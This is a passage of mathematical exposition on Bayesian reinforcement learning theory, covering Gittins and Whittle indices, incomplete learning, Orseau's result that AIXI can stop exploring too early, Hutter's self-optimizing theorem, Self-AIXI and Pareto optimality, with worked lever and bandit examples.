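The index theorem also fails when the agent maximizes an undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps. Suppose it has two pulls left. Arm A always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. Arm B has a success rate of 1/2 with probability 5/7 and a success rate of 1 with probability 2/7. If these are the only arms, starting with A gives an expected total of 1.321 and starting with B gives 1.286, so the agent should start with A. With a third arm whose reward is always 0.65, starting with A gives 1.325, starting with B gives 1.339, and starting with the third arm gives 1.30, so the agent should start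 with B. No index can produce this reversal, because an index ranks A and B the same way regardless of the other arms.

For a finite horizon, one can still define an index by allowing only stopping rules that stop by the horizon, and then pull the arm with the highest index. Lattimore (2015) studies this strategy for Gaussian rewards in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. He points out that, contrary to an earlier claim, it is not Bayes-optimal, and that the index policy is optimal in full generality only under geometric discounting. He then examines how well the strategy performs for given true means, instead of on average over the prior.

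The measure is *regret*, the expected total reward that the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the best arm's mean and arm i's mean. For an agent that starts with a flat prior and has n steps, Lattimore proved that

regret ≤ c · Σᵢ (log n / Δᵢ + Δᵢ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Apart from the constant, no strategy that does reasonably well for all possible means can improve on this rate as n grows. Lattimore also proved a bound that grows as √(Kn log n) for K arms, whatever the gaps, up to a term for the size of the gaps themselves. The best possible rate here is √(Kn), so this bound is too large by a factor of √(log n). Neither result gives the value of its constant, so they describe how fast regret grows but not how large it is.

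The guarantee depends on how the index changes with the number m of steps left. For large m, the index exceeds the posterior mean by approximately σ√(2 log(m/(log m)^(3/2))), where σ is the posterior standard deviation. An agent with a long horizon therefore gives rarely pulled arms a large bonus, whereas with a fixed γ the index policy can settle on the wrong arm forever. The bonus vanishes near the end. UCB, a standard method that adds a margin of uncertainty to each arm's average, instead increases this margin over time. The proof is difficult mainly because the bonus shrinks. It has to show that the agent pulls good arms often enough in the first half to avoid mistakes in the second.

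The logarithmic rate also holds for any Gaussian prior with positive variance, but only in the limit of large n. For two arms, Lattimore proved the same guarantees for the Bayes-optimal policy by comparing it with the index strategy. In his simulations, the index strategy with a flat prior was competitive with UCB, Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Restless arms and Whittle's index

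An arm is *restless* if its state can change while the agent is not playing it. The machine with two settings has a related problem, because using one setting changes what the other will do next. Most MDPs violate the premise of frozen arms in this way.

In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed an index for restless arms. In his problem, the agent must play exactly m of n arms at every step, and he relaxed this rule to require only m on average. A payment λ for every arm that rests can enforce the average, and the problem then splits into n single-arm problems. The Whittle index of an arm in a given state is the payment at which playing and resting are equally good. If an arm's state stays fixed while it rests, the payment is equivalent to an alternative arm with a known, constant reward, so the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

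The definition makes sense only if raising λ never turns a state in which the agent should rest into one in which it should play. This condition is called indexability. Glazebrook, Ruiz-Hernandez and Kirkbride (2006), in *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems*, report that Whittle's index performs strongly but that having to establish indexability remains an obstacle. They use Gittins's theory to prove indexability for several general families. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (2020) adds two general sufficient conditions and an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of states.

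The Whittle index policy can choose badly even when the arms are indexable. Suppose one arm holds a prize of 0.9 that the agent can collect at any time, and another holds a prize of 0.8 that disappears unless the agent collects it now. The Whittle indices are 0.9 and 0.8, so the policy takes the larger prize and loses the smaller one. Taking the smaller prize first gives 0.8 + 0.9γ, which is 1.61 at γ = 0.9.

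A finite horizon also makes arms restless if the state includes the number of steps left, since this number falls whether or not the agent plays the arm. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* uses Whittle's index with the number of patients still to be treated as part of each arm's state, and notes that earlier work found the rule near-optimal in several cases. But the index is meant to maximize reward, which is only one of the purposes of a trial. The designs that benefit patients most have very low statistical power, and because they assign treatments deterministically, they can introduce selection bias.

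When there are many arms, Whittle's relaxation has little effect on the best achievable reward per arm. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as m and n grow in a fixed proportion, the best policies under the exact and relaxed rules achieve asymptotically the same reward per arm. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) surveys research on the separate question of whether the index policy does as well as the best policy, and on arms with more than two actions.

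## What a Bayes-optimal agent learns and what it leaves unlearned

If the true environment μ is in M, a Bayes-optimal agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### The weight of the true environment

Suppose the agent follows some policy π in μ, and the prior weight w(μ) is positive. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of μ by μ(e | ha)/ξ(e | ha), so it multiplies 1/w(μ | h) by the inverse ratio. Since percept e occurs with probability μ(e | ha), the expected value of this inverse ratio is

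Σ_e μ(e | ha) · ξ(e | ha)/μ(e | ha) = Σ_e ξ(e | ha) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the percepts that are possible in μ. The expected value of 1/w(μ | h) therefore never rises. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a supermartingale, or a martingale if its expected value stays exactly the same. A nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so w(μ | h) converges to a limit above zero. Misleading percepts can lower the weight of the true environment, but the probability that it ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most 1/10.

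The weight also cannot exceed 1, which limits the total error of the agent's predictions. The expected growth of log w(μ | h) in one step equals the relative entropy between the predictions of μ and ξ, a measure of their difference that is zero only if they agree. So over the agent's whole life, these differences add up to at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits in expectation. With 36 equally likely positions for the dispenser in the earlier grid example, the limit is about 5.2 bits. For AIXI, it is K(μ) bits, the length of the shortest program for the true environment.

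### Merging of opinions

Once the weight of μ settles, the predictions of ξ settle too. Let F be a possible future of any length after history h, with the agent following π. By Bayes' rule,

μ(F | h)/ξ(F | h) = w(μ | hF)/w(μ | h).

When w(μ | h) is close to its limit, the right-hand side is close to 1 for nearly all the futures that μ produces. The agent therefore gives these futures nearly the same probability as μ does, no matter how long they are.

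This is a special case of the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem requires that every event with probability zero under the agent's beliefs also has true probability zero. The mixture meets this condition because it gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. It follows that, with probability 1, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true probability of any future event goes to zero, even for statements about the infinite future. Leike gives the example of an observer in a world where all ravens are black, who becomes ever more certain of this despite having seen only finitely many ravens.

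A policy's value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so its values in ξ and μ differ by at most this largest difference in probability. Hence

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0 with probability 1,

where h is the history that π itself produces in μ. This result is called *on-policy value convergence*. It holds for every policy, including π_ξ, and for every discount scheme in use here. The environment can have traps and unlimited memory, as long as it is in M.

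### Actions the agent stops taking

In the lever problem at γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever if its prior weight p for ν₁, the environment where the lever gives a reward, is below 1/11. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the posterior never changes, and in ν₁ the agent loses half of the attainable reward forever.

This is consistent with on-policy convergence, because the agent's estimate of its own policy's value is exactly right. With p = 0.05, the agent estimates that always pulling the lever has value 0.05. In ν₁ the true value is 1, but the agent never receives a percept that could correct the estimate.

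An agent can also start exploring and stop too early because of bad luck. Suppose it chooses between a sure reward of 0.65 and a Bernoulli arm with a uniform prior. At γ = 0.9 the arm's Gittins index is 0.7029, so the agent tries it. The index drops to 0.5001 if the first pull fails, and to 0.6346 if the first pull succeeds and the second fails. Both values are below 0.65, so in either case the agent never pulls the arm again. If the arm's true success rate is 0.9, these two cases have probabilities 0.1 and 0.09. The agent therefore has at least a 19% chance of abandoning the better arm after one or two pulls, and it then loses an average of 0.25 per step forever.

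### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists studied this problem well before AIXI. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how likely customers are to buy at each price. With two prices, this is a two-armed Bernoulli bandit. Rothschild found that a seller who follows the optimal discounted policy may never learn which price is better. Two sellers with the same prior and the same kind of customers can therefore end up charging different prices forever, just because their first few customers behaved differently.

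In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied a more general problem, in which an agent with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards controls a random process with unknown parameters. They showed that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge to a limit distribution, which may or may not be concentrated at the true parameters. Complete learning is optimal in some cases but not in others.

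A Bayes-optimal agent can stop learning even if almost every other action would be informative. Suppose a seller knows that expected sales at price x are either 6 − x or 10 − 3x, and considers the two equally likely. Average demand is then 8 − 2x, and a price of 2 maximizes expected revenue for the current period. But at this price expected sales are 4 in both cases. If the random variation in sales is also the same, the seller learns nothing about which case is true. The best price is 3 in the first case and about 1.67 in the second. The seller could eventually find out which case is true by repeatedly charging any price other than 2, but a sufficiently impatient seller charges 2 forever.

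Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that optimal learning is incomplete in discounted bandits with any number of arms. "Endogenous" means that the agent's own choices determine which data it receives. Their result generalizes Rothschild's and a 1992 result by Banks and Sundaram, which covers general reward distributions and priors over finitely many possibilities.

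These results require discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists as one of the field's "myths" the claim that the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning, because the claim is true only with discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version leads to complete learning.

### Orseau's argument about AIXI

AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment, but it does not always explore enough to become optimal. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture that AIXI's value, averaged over time, approaches the optimal value in every computable stochastic environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) attributes this conjecture to Hutter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a stronger conjecture, in which the value itself converges to the optimum with probability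 1. Orseau's result rules out this version as well.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ with two actions, "stay" and "try". Staying always gives a reward of 1/2. Trying at step t sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and lasts until at most 1/t of the discount weight remains. At γ = 0.9, a detour takes 44 steps if it starts at step 100 and 132 steps if it starts at step 1,000,000. We assume that the agent's policy is deterministic.

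1. Suppose the agent tries infinitely often in μ. Each time it starts a detour, the value of its policy in μ is at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate V∗(ξ | h) approaches this value. At late detours, the estimate is therefore close to zero.
3. The environment μ is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below w(μ). Staying forever is worth 1/2 in μ and therefore at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture. Since V∗(ξ | h) is the value of the best policy in the mixture, it is also at least w(μ)/2.
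4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other when t is large enough. The agent therefore tries only finitely often, and after some step t₀ it always stays.
5. Let ν be an environment that is identical to μ up to step t₀, but in which trying pays 1 at every later step. The agent has the same history in ν as in μ up to t₀. After that it only stays, which pays 1/2 in both. It never discovers the difference, and its value in ν is 1/2 forever, while the optimal value is 1.

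The environment ν is computable because a program for it can contain the number t₀, even if no program could work out t₀. AIXI therefore gives ν a positive prior weight. If ν is the true environment, its posterior weight also stays above zero forever, but it never becomes large enough to justify another detour.

The proof works only if the detours become longer. A single unrewarded step at γ = 0.9 would reduce the agent's value by only 0.05, which would not contradict step 3. The proof also gives no practical estimate of when exploration ends. If μ has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the contradiction appears only after about two million steps, but the agent may stop exploring much earlier.

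The argument applies to any countable class that contains μ and a version of ν for every possible t₀, whatever positive weights they have, so it doesn't depend on AIXI's particular prior. Priors built to suppress exploration make the problem worse, but the argument doesn't need one. It doesn't apply to every class, however. In ergodic MDPs with finitely many states, for example, a Bayes-optimal agent does explore enough if its effective horizon grows without limit.

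### Is it rational to stop exploring?

In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau concluded that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, but that its behavior is "still the most rational one". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior, although others may get more reward in a particular environment.

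This defense is correct if the standard is V(π, ξ), the expected reward under the prior. Orseau's result concerns V(π, μ), the expected reward in the true environment, and a policy can maximize V(π, ξ) without maximizing V(π, μ). The same distinction matters in clinical trials and other finite bandit problems, where *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* shows that other designs can outperform the Bayes-optimal one in some scenarios.

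The strength of the defense depends on where the prior comes from. Suppose one lever in twenty is known to be good, so that p = 0.05 is a real frequency. If twenty agents each pull a different lever once and then act on the result, the one with the good lever gains 0.5 in value and the other nineteen lose 0.05 each. The twenty agents have a net loss of 0.45, so refusing to pull is sensible even though it is a mistake for one of them.

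AIXI's prior weights have no such basis, since they depend on the lengths of programs on an arbitrarily chosen universal machine. Data can correct a poor choice of prior for an agent that only predicts, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI retains the bias of its prior indefinitely. In the lever problem at γ = 0.9, an agent with p = 0.10 pulls and one with p = 0.09 does not. If pulling yields the higher reward, the first agent receives 1 forever and the second receives 0.5 forever. Their opinions would merge if they saw the same data, but they never see the same data because they choose different actions.

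*From AGI to ASI* also states that AIXI stops exploring once it has "sufficient certainty about the environment". This can mislead, because the certainty required depends on how much reward the agent gives up by exploring and on the discount factor. An agent that maximizes only the next reward refuses to pull the lever at p = 0.49, when it is almost as uncertain as it can be.

Expected reward under the prior also gives very little weight to what happens in the long run. Suppose an agent with p = 0.05 plays safe for 50 steps, then pulls the lever once and acts on the result. The table compares this policy with two others at γ = 0.9:

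| Policy | Value under the prior at the start | Value in ν₁ at the start | Value in ν₁ from step 52 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5 |
| Pull once at the start, then act on the result | 0.4775 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Play safe for 50 steps, pull once, then act on the result | 0.4999 | 0.5026 | 1 |

The late pull lowers the expected value, measured at the start, by about 0.0001, and it guarantees that the agent learns which environment it is in. Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved more generally, in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, that for any ε above zero, some policy within ε of the Bayes-optimal value lets the agent learn every parameter that the data can identify, while other policies within ε behave very differently in the long run. However, a Bayes-optimal agent would not make the late pull, because at step 51 it faces the same choice as at the start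 and plays safe again.

The failure Orseau found can be avoided in some settings. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that explores more than AIXI. With geometric discounting, it becomes optimal on average over time in every deterministic computable environment, although no program can compute its policy. But they note that this standard ignores permanent damage. An agent that enters an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

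## Self-optimizing environment classes

A policy is self-optimizing for a class M if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment in M. Bayes-optimal policies sometimes lack this property, as in the lever example and Orseau's example of ever-longer detours. Hutter proved in 2002 that Bayes-optimal policies are self-optimizing for M whenever self-optimizing policies for M exist.

### The theorem and its proof

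Call V∗(ν) − V(π, ν) the loss of policy π in environment ν. The theorem has three premises:

- The class M is finite or countable, it contains μ, and the prior gives every member a positive weight.
- Rewards are bounded, so with rewards between 0 and 1 no loss exceeds 1.
- There is a sequence of policies whose loss goes to zero in every environment in M.

Then the loss of the Bayes-optimal policies also goes to zero in every environment in M. The third premise is necessary, because if the conclusion holds, the Bayes-optimal policies themselves form such a sequence. Hutter showed that it is also sufficient. The environments can have unlimited memory and need no states. The agent doesn't have to know the rival policies, so a mathematician can design them by hand purely for the proof.

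The proof rests on one inequality. For any rival policy π′,

V∗(μ) − V(π_ξ, μ) ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ_ν w(ν) · [V∗(ν) − V(π′, ν)].

The loss of the Bayes-optimal policy in the true environment is therefore at most the prior-weighted loss of the rival, divided by the prior weight of the true environment. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Consider the weighted loss of the Bayes-optimal policy, Σ_ν w(ν)[V∗(ν) − V(π_ξ, ν)]. No term is negative, so the single term for μ is at most the whole sum.
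2. Because value is linear in the environment, the sum equals Σ_ν w(ν)V∗(ν) − V(π_ξ, ξ). No policy has a higher value in ξ than π_ξ, so replacing π_ξ with π′ can only increase the sum.
3. Dividing by w(μ) gives the inequality.

If the rival's loss goes to zero in every environment, its weighted loss does too. In an infinite class, the loss may shrink far more slowly in some environments than in others, but finitely many environments hold all but a fraction ε of the prior weight. The rest contribute at most ε to the weighted loss, however slowly the loss shrinks in them.

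### One policy for each horizon

In the first version of the theorem, the agent has a lifetime of m steps, and its value is its expected average reward over those steps. The theorem concerns a sequence of agents with longer and longer lifetimes.

In the lever problem, pulling first gives an expected total of pm + (1−p)(m−1)/2, and always playing safe gives m/2. The agent therefore pulls if

p > 1/(m+1).

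For any positive p, an agent with a long enough life pulls the lever. We can compare this with the inequality by using "pull once, then act on the result" as the rival policy. This policy loses nothing in ν₁ and 1/(2m) in ν₂, so the Bayes-optimal loss in ν₁ is at most (1−p)/(2pm), which is 9.5/m at p = 0.05. With that p and m = 19, the agent is indifferent between pulling and playing safe. If it plays safe in ν₁, it loses 1/2, which equals 9.5/19, so the bound is tight in this case.

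This version doesn't imply that a single agent improves with age, because each horizon has its own policy. With p = 0.05, an agent that lives for 18 steps never pulls the lever, while one that lives for 20 steps pulls it immediately. Extending the horizon during the agent's life is a risky fix, since Hutter warns that a horizon such as k² at step k can lead to very poor performance.

### One policy for all time

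Discounting removes the fixed horizon, so one policy π_ξ can serve for all time. The same three steps, with posterior weights in place of prior weights, show that after every history h

V∗(μ | h) − V(π_ξ, μ | h) ≤ (1/w(μ | h)) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · [V∗(ν | h) − V(π′ₜ, ν | h)].

Here π′ₜ is a rival policy used from step t onward. The rival policies for different steps don't have to be consistent with each other, although π_ξ is a single consistent policy.

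The factor 1/w(μ | h) stays bounded with probability 1, because the posterior weight of the true environment converges to a limit above zero. In an infinite class, the other weights could drift toward environments where the rivals are slow to succeed. The same supermartingale argument limits this drift, because it shows that if a group of environments has total prior weight δ, the probability that its posterior weight ever reaches c is at most δ/(c·w(μ)).

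The values now depend on the history, including the agent's past actions, and the conclusion holds for a given action history only if the premise does. We want the conclusion for the history that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, but that history is hard to characterize, so Hutter advises proving the premise for all action histories.

The lever with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05 shows why this matters. Along its own history, the policy "pull once, then act on the result" is optimal in both environments from the second step on. But the Bayes-optimal agent's history contains only safe actions, so an agent that takes over at step t with a different policy still doesn't know what the lever does. It loses 0.05 in ν₂ if it pulls and 0.5 in ν₁ if it never does. Neither loss shrinks as t grows, so the premise fails on this history and the theorem doesn't apply.

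### Why the effective horizon must grow

Under geometric discounting, the next reward always has the same share of the remaining weight, so an experiment reduces the value by as much at step 1,000,000 as at step 1. With the weights γₖ = 1/k², the next reward's share at step t is about 1/t, so a failed pull at step 1,000 reduces the value by only about 0.0005. With these weights, a rival that pulls as soon as it takes over satisfies the premise on every history of safe actions, so the Bayes-optimal agent must eventually pull for any positive p.

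We can calculate when it does. Delaying the pull from step t to step t+1 forgoes γₜ/2 if the lever pays and saves (γₜ − γₜ₊₁)/2 if it doesn't. The agent should therefore pull at the first step where

pγₜ > (1−p)(γₜ − γₜ₊₁).

With p = 0.05 and weights 1/k², the agent plays safe for 36 steps and pulls at step 37. With geometric discounting, the condition becomes p > (1−p)(1−γ), which rearranges to the earlier threshold, p > (1−γ)/(2−γ), and doesn't depend on t.

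Hutter's general requirement is that γₜ₊₁/γₜ approaches 1. The right-hand side of the pulling condition then becomes negligible compared with γₜ, so every positive p is eventually large enough to satisfy the condition.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

To apply the theorem to ergodic MDPs, we need a rival that succeeds in all of them. Hutter uses a simple one that, in a lifetime of m steps, acts at random for the first k₀ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and then follows the optimal policy for these estimates.

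Random actions work because an ergodic MDP with finitely many states has a path from any state to any other in at most |S|−1 steps. If T is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the agent follows this path with probability at least (T/|A|)^(|S|−1). The expected number of times each possible transition occurs therefore grows in proportion to k₀, and the estimation errors shrink as k₀^(−1/2).

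The loss comes from exploration, which takes up a fraction k₀/m of the agent's life, and from errors in the estimates, which reduce the average reward by an amount of order k₀^(−1/2). Choosing k₀ of order m^(2/3) balances the two and makes the total loss in average reward of order m^(−1/3). Leaving constants aside, an agent with a life of a million steps would explore for 10,000 of them, and each part of the loss would be about 0.01.

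The constants can be very large. With ten states, two actions and T = 1/2, the lower bound on the probability of reaching a given state in nine steps is 1 in 262,144. Hutter did not try to optimize the method. Its total loss over m steps grows as m^(2/3), while the lower bound for MDPs that Leike cites grows as √m.

The inequality implies that the Bayes-optimal policies are self-optimizing for every finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs, such as the class of all ergodic MDPs with rational transition probabilities. For a finite class, their loss is also at most of order m^(−1/3), with an extra factor of 1/w(μ). An infinite class has no such common rate, because the constants may be unbounded across its MDPs.

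For the discounted version, the comparison policy that takes over at step t ignores the past, explores for a while and then exploits. It can reach every state from the agent's current state, so the premise holds for all action histories. Because the horizon grows, the exploration eventually uses little of the remaining weight. With weights of 1/k², exploring for 100 steps from step 10,000 uses about 1% of it. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, 100 steps of exploration use more than 99.99%, whenever they start. Hutter describes the resulting policy as the first purely Bayesian one that is self-optimizing for ergodic MDPs without a preset horizon.

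### A lever with a trap

Suppose that in ν₂, pulling the lever gives a reward of 0, and every later action, including the safe one, also gives 0. Nothing changes in ν₁, where pulling always gives 1.

Pulling first is now worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p. Always playing safe is worth 1/2. Pulling later gives a weighted average of these two values, so the agent pulls only if p exceeds 1/2, whatever γ is. In the original problem, a patient agent pulls even when p is small because a failed pull loses only one step of reward. Here a failed pull loses all future reward, so patience raises the possible loss as much as the possible gain.

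No policy is self-optimizing for this two-member class. Until the first pull, both environments give the same percepts, so the policy behaves the same way in both. Let x be the expected share of the total weight that falls on the first pull and everything after it. The policy's loss is at least (1−x)/2 in ν₁ and is x/2 in ν₂. These losses add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more for every horizon and discount scheme.

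We have to measure these losses from before the pull, because after a pull in ν₂ the optimal value is 0 and every policy attains it. The discounted version measures values from the current history, so under it an agent that pulls at the first step is optimal in both environments from step 2 on. On a history of safe actions, the agent can still choose whether to pull, and no sequence of rival policies satisfies the premise.

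A trap is harmless if it is the same in every environment in the class. Suppose the original lever problem had a third action that ended all reward in both environments. An agent that never took it would lose nothing in either one. The trap version is difficult because the action that leads to disaster in ν₂ is the one the agent needs in ν₁.

Adding a single environment to a class can thus destroy the self-optimizing property, but removing environments never does. Orseau showed that AIXI's value can stay at half the optimum forever. The theorem then implies that, on the history AIXI produces in that case, no sequence of policies is self-optimizing for the class of computable environments.

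### Environments that forgive mistakes

Hutter lists other classes with the property besides ergodic MDPs: prediction problems, repeated games, some POMDPs, and MDPs in which the next percept depends on the last k steps instead of only the last one. In all these classes, early mistakes do limited damage.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, made this idea precise. They developed the concept of a value-stable environment from *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*. Imagine two agents, one that has acted optimally from the start and one that has made k possibly bad moves and then learns what the environment is. The environment is value-stable if, from any such history h, the second agent has a policy for which

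P(R∗ − R > d(k) + nε | h) ≤ φ(n).

Here R∗ is the first agent's reward over the next n steps and R is the second agent's. The allowance d(k) must grow more slowly than k, and the probabilities φ(n) must have a finite sum and not depend on the history. Both d and φ may depend on ε. In short, the second agent must be able to catch up except for a loss that is small compared with the time it wasted.

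Every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. For deterministic environments, the policy adopts one environment as its current hypothesis and collects nearly the reward attainable under it. It then tests a second environment with a higher attainable average reward by acting as if that one were true. If the reward doesn't appear, it rejects the second environment. If the reward does appear, the policy alternates between the two with increasing precision until the history contradicts one of them. In the stochastic case, a history rarely rules out an environment, so the policy rejects an environment ν when the ratio of the history's probability under ν to its probability under the mixture falls below a decreasing threshold.

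Ryabko and Hutter measure success by long-run average reward. They note that this agrees with the limit of discounted value under fairly general conditions, in which case their result also applies to discounted value. The guarantee extends to the Bayes-optimal policy only if Hutter's premise holds under his own definitions of value.

Finite-state ergodic MDPs are value-stable with d(k) = 0. A bandit with infinitely many arms may or may not be value-stable. Suppose the agent can play the current arm, move up one arm, or move down. If moving down always leads back to the first arm, the environment is value-stable. If moving down goes back only one arm, and only the first arm gives reward, then k moves up take k moves to undo. The loss is proportional to the time wasted, so the environment is not value-stable.

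The environment is still *recoverable*, meaning the agent can always eventually regain the optimal long-run average. For countable classes of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter proved the weaker result that some policy comes arbitrarily close to the optimal average infinitely often, though it may fall far below that average in between.

Slow recovery can make learning impossible even without traps. In another of their examples, action *a* always gives a reward of 1. In environment ν₀, action *b* always gives 0. In each environment νₛ, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, *b* gives 2 once the agent has taken *a* at least s times and has at some point taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. To rule out all of these environments, the agent has to keep making runs of *b* that take up more than half of its life so far. In ν₀, each run pulls its average reward below 1/2, although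 always taking *a* would give 1. If it stops making these runs, it misses the reward of 2 in some νₛ. Orseau's detours create the same dilemma, because the reward lost to each new test grows with the agent's horizon.

If we remove ν₀ from this class, a self-optimizing policy exists, although none of the remaining environments is value-stable. Value-stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Countability also matters. In the class of all deterministic observation sequences, every deterministic predictor is wrong at every step on some sequence, so no deterministic policy is self-optimizing, even though each environment is value-stable.

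Countable classes of prediction problems admit self-optimizing policies, even without a growing horizon. If the observations don't depend on the agent's actions and the agent knows how its predictions will be scored, it learns the same things whatever it does. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) remark in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that there may not yet be widely recognized classes that allow self-optimizing policies under geometric discounting. Pure prediction is such a class, but only because the agent doesn't need to explore.

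For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker goal. They define the worst-case optimal value as the average reward that the agent can get after any finite sequence of actions, and they give conditions under which some policy always achieves at least this value. In the trap version of the lever, the worst-case optimal value is 1 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂. A policy that meets the goal must therefore eventually pull the lever, which leads into the trap if ν₂ is true. A Bayes-optimal agent with p below 1/2 avoids the trap but does not meet the goal.

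### Self-AIXI

Hutter's inequality uses only one fact about the Bayes-optimal policy, that no other policy has a higher value in the mixture. Catt and colleagues used this to extend the theorem to Self-AIXI, an agent that doesn't plan.

Self-AIXI combines the mixture ξ over environments with a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It updates ζ on its own actions to predict what it will do next. At each step, it calculates the value of every action, assuming that its later actions will follow ζ, and takes the action with the highest value. It maximizes over only one action, whereas expectimax also maximizes over every later action. The design resembles programs such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves that their own search recommends. In experiments with simplified versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

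Because Self-AIXI takes the best action at every step, its value in ξ is at least that of ζ. Catt and colleagues add the assumption that the value of ζ in ξ is at least that of the rival π′ₜ, minus an error that goes to zero. Hutter's inequality then holds for Self-AIXI with this error added to the sum, so Self-AIXI is self-optimizing wherever the other premises hold. But much of this result comes from the extra assumption, which amounts to assuming that the behavior the agent predicts for itself eventually becomes nearly as good as the rival's. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found interesting classes that satisfy it together with the other premises.

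Their main theorem states that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but two of its assumptions are problematic. The first is that the agent's shortfall from the optimum after actions it doesn't take is not much larger than after those it does. At γ = 0.9, the ratio of these shortfalls must stay below about 1.11. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that nobody has proved this condition for any combination of classes. The second assumption is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which is hard to arrange because that policy depends on the class. Wyeth and colleagues solved the second problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

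*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a case in which Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI even though the policy class contains its policy. A small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the agent knows its environment. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and pulling a lever gives 0, but after two pulls in a row every later step gives 1. At γ = 0.9, pulling twice is worth 0.81. Whether Self-AIXI makes the first pull depends on the probability q that ζ assigns to the second. If ζ otherwise predicts safe actions forever, the first pull is worth 0.81q + 0.45(1−q), which is more than 0.5 only if q is above about 0.14. With a lower q, the agent never makes the first pull and never learns that it would have made the second, much as the lever agent in the original problem fails to learn about its environment.

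Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the proof by changing the agent. Their version takes a random action with a small fixed probability at each step, so it keeps observing what it does after unusual actions. Without the condition on actions not taken, they prove that its loss along its own history eventually stays below some ε that depends on the rate of random actions. In the trap version of the lever, however, this agent is certain to pull it eventually, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the agent loses by doing so.

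Kim and Lee also show that an agent can do well on its own history without being self-optimizing. Their agent AIQI has no model of the environment and predicts its future reward directly from past returns. It is nearly optimal in the long run when it learns from its own actions. But Hutter's theorem also covers histories produced by another policy, on which AIQI can fail even when a self-optimizing policy exists. AIQI learns how good each action is if the other policy continues afterward, so it undervalues an action that leads to high reward only with a better continuation. A Bayes-optimal agent can work out the value of that continuation from its model of the environment.

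## Pareto optimality and dogmatic priors

Many classes have no self-optimizing policy, but we can still ask whether another policy would do better than a Bayes-optimal policy in some environments without doing worse in any. One policy *dominates* another if its value is at least as high in every environment in M and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it.

Hutter proved that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, whatever the class. Suppose that some policy π′ dominated π_ξ. Value is linear in the environment and every weight is positive, so

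V(π′, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) V(π′, ν) > Σ_ν w(ν) V(π_ξ, ν) = V(π_ξ, ξ).

But no policy has a higher value in ξ than π_ξ, so π′ cannot exist.

In the lever problem at γ = 0.9, the policy "pull once, then act on the result" has value 1 in ν₁ and 0.45 in ν₂. A policy that keeps pulling forever after a reward of 0 has value 1 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂. The first policy dominates the second, so the second is not Bayes-optimal under any prior that gives both environments positive weight. But an agent that is certain of ν₁ (p = 1) is indifferent between the two policies, because they differ in value only in ν₂, which has zero weight in its prior.

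Pareto optimality rules out little else in this problem. Compared with always playing safe, an agent that waits k steps before its single test pull gains 0.5 · 0.9ᵏ in ν₁ and loses 0.05 · 0.9ᵏ in ν₂. All of these policies are Pareto optimal, and so is always playing safe.

Hutter also proved a stronger property, *balanced Pareto optimality*. For every rival π′,

Σ_ν w(ν) · [V(π_ξ, ν) − V(π′, ν)] ≥ 0.

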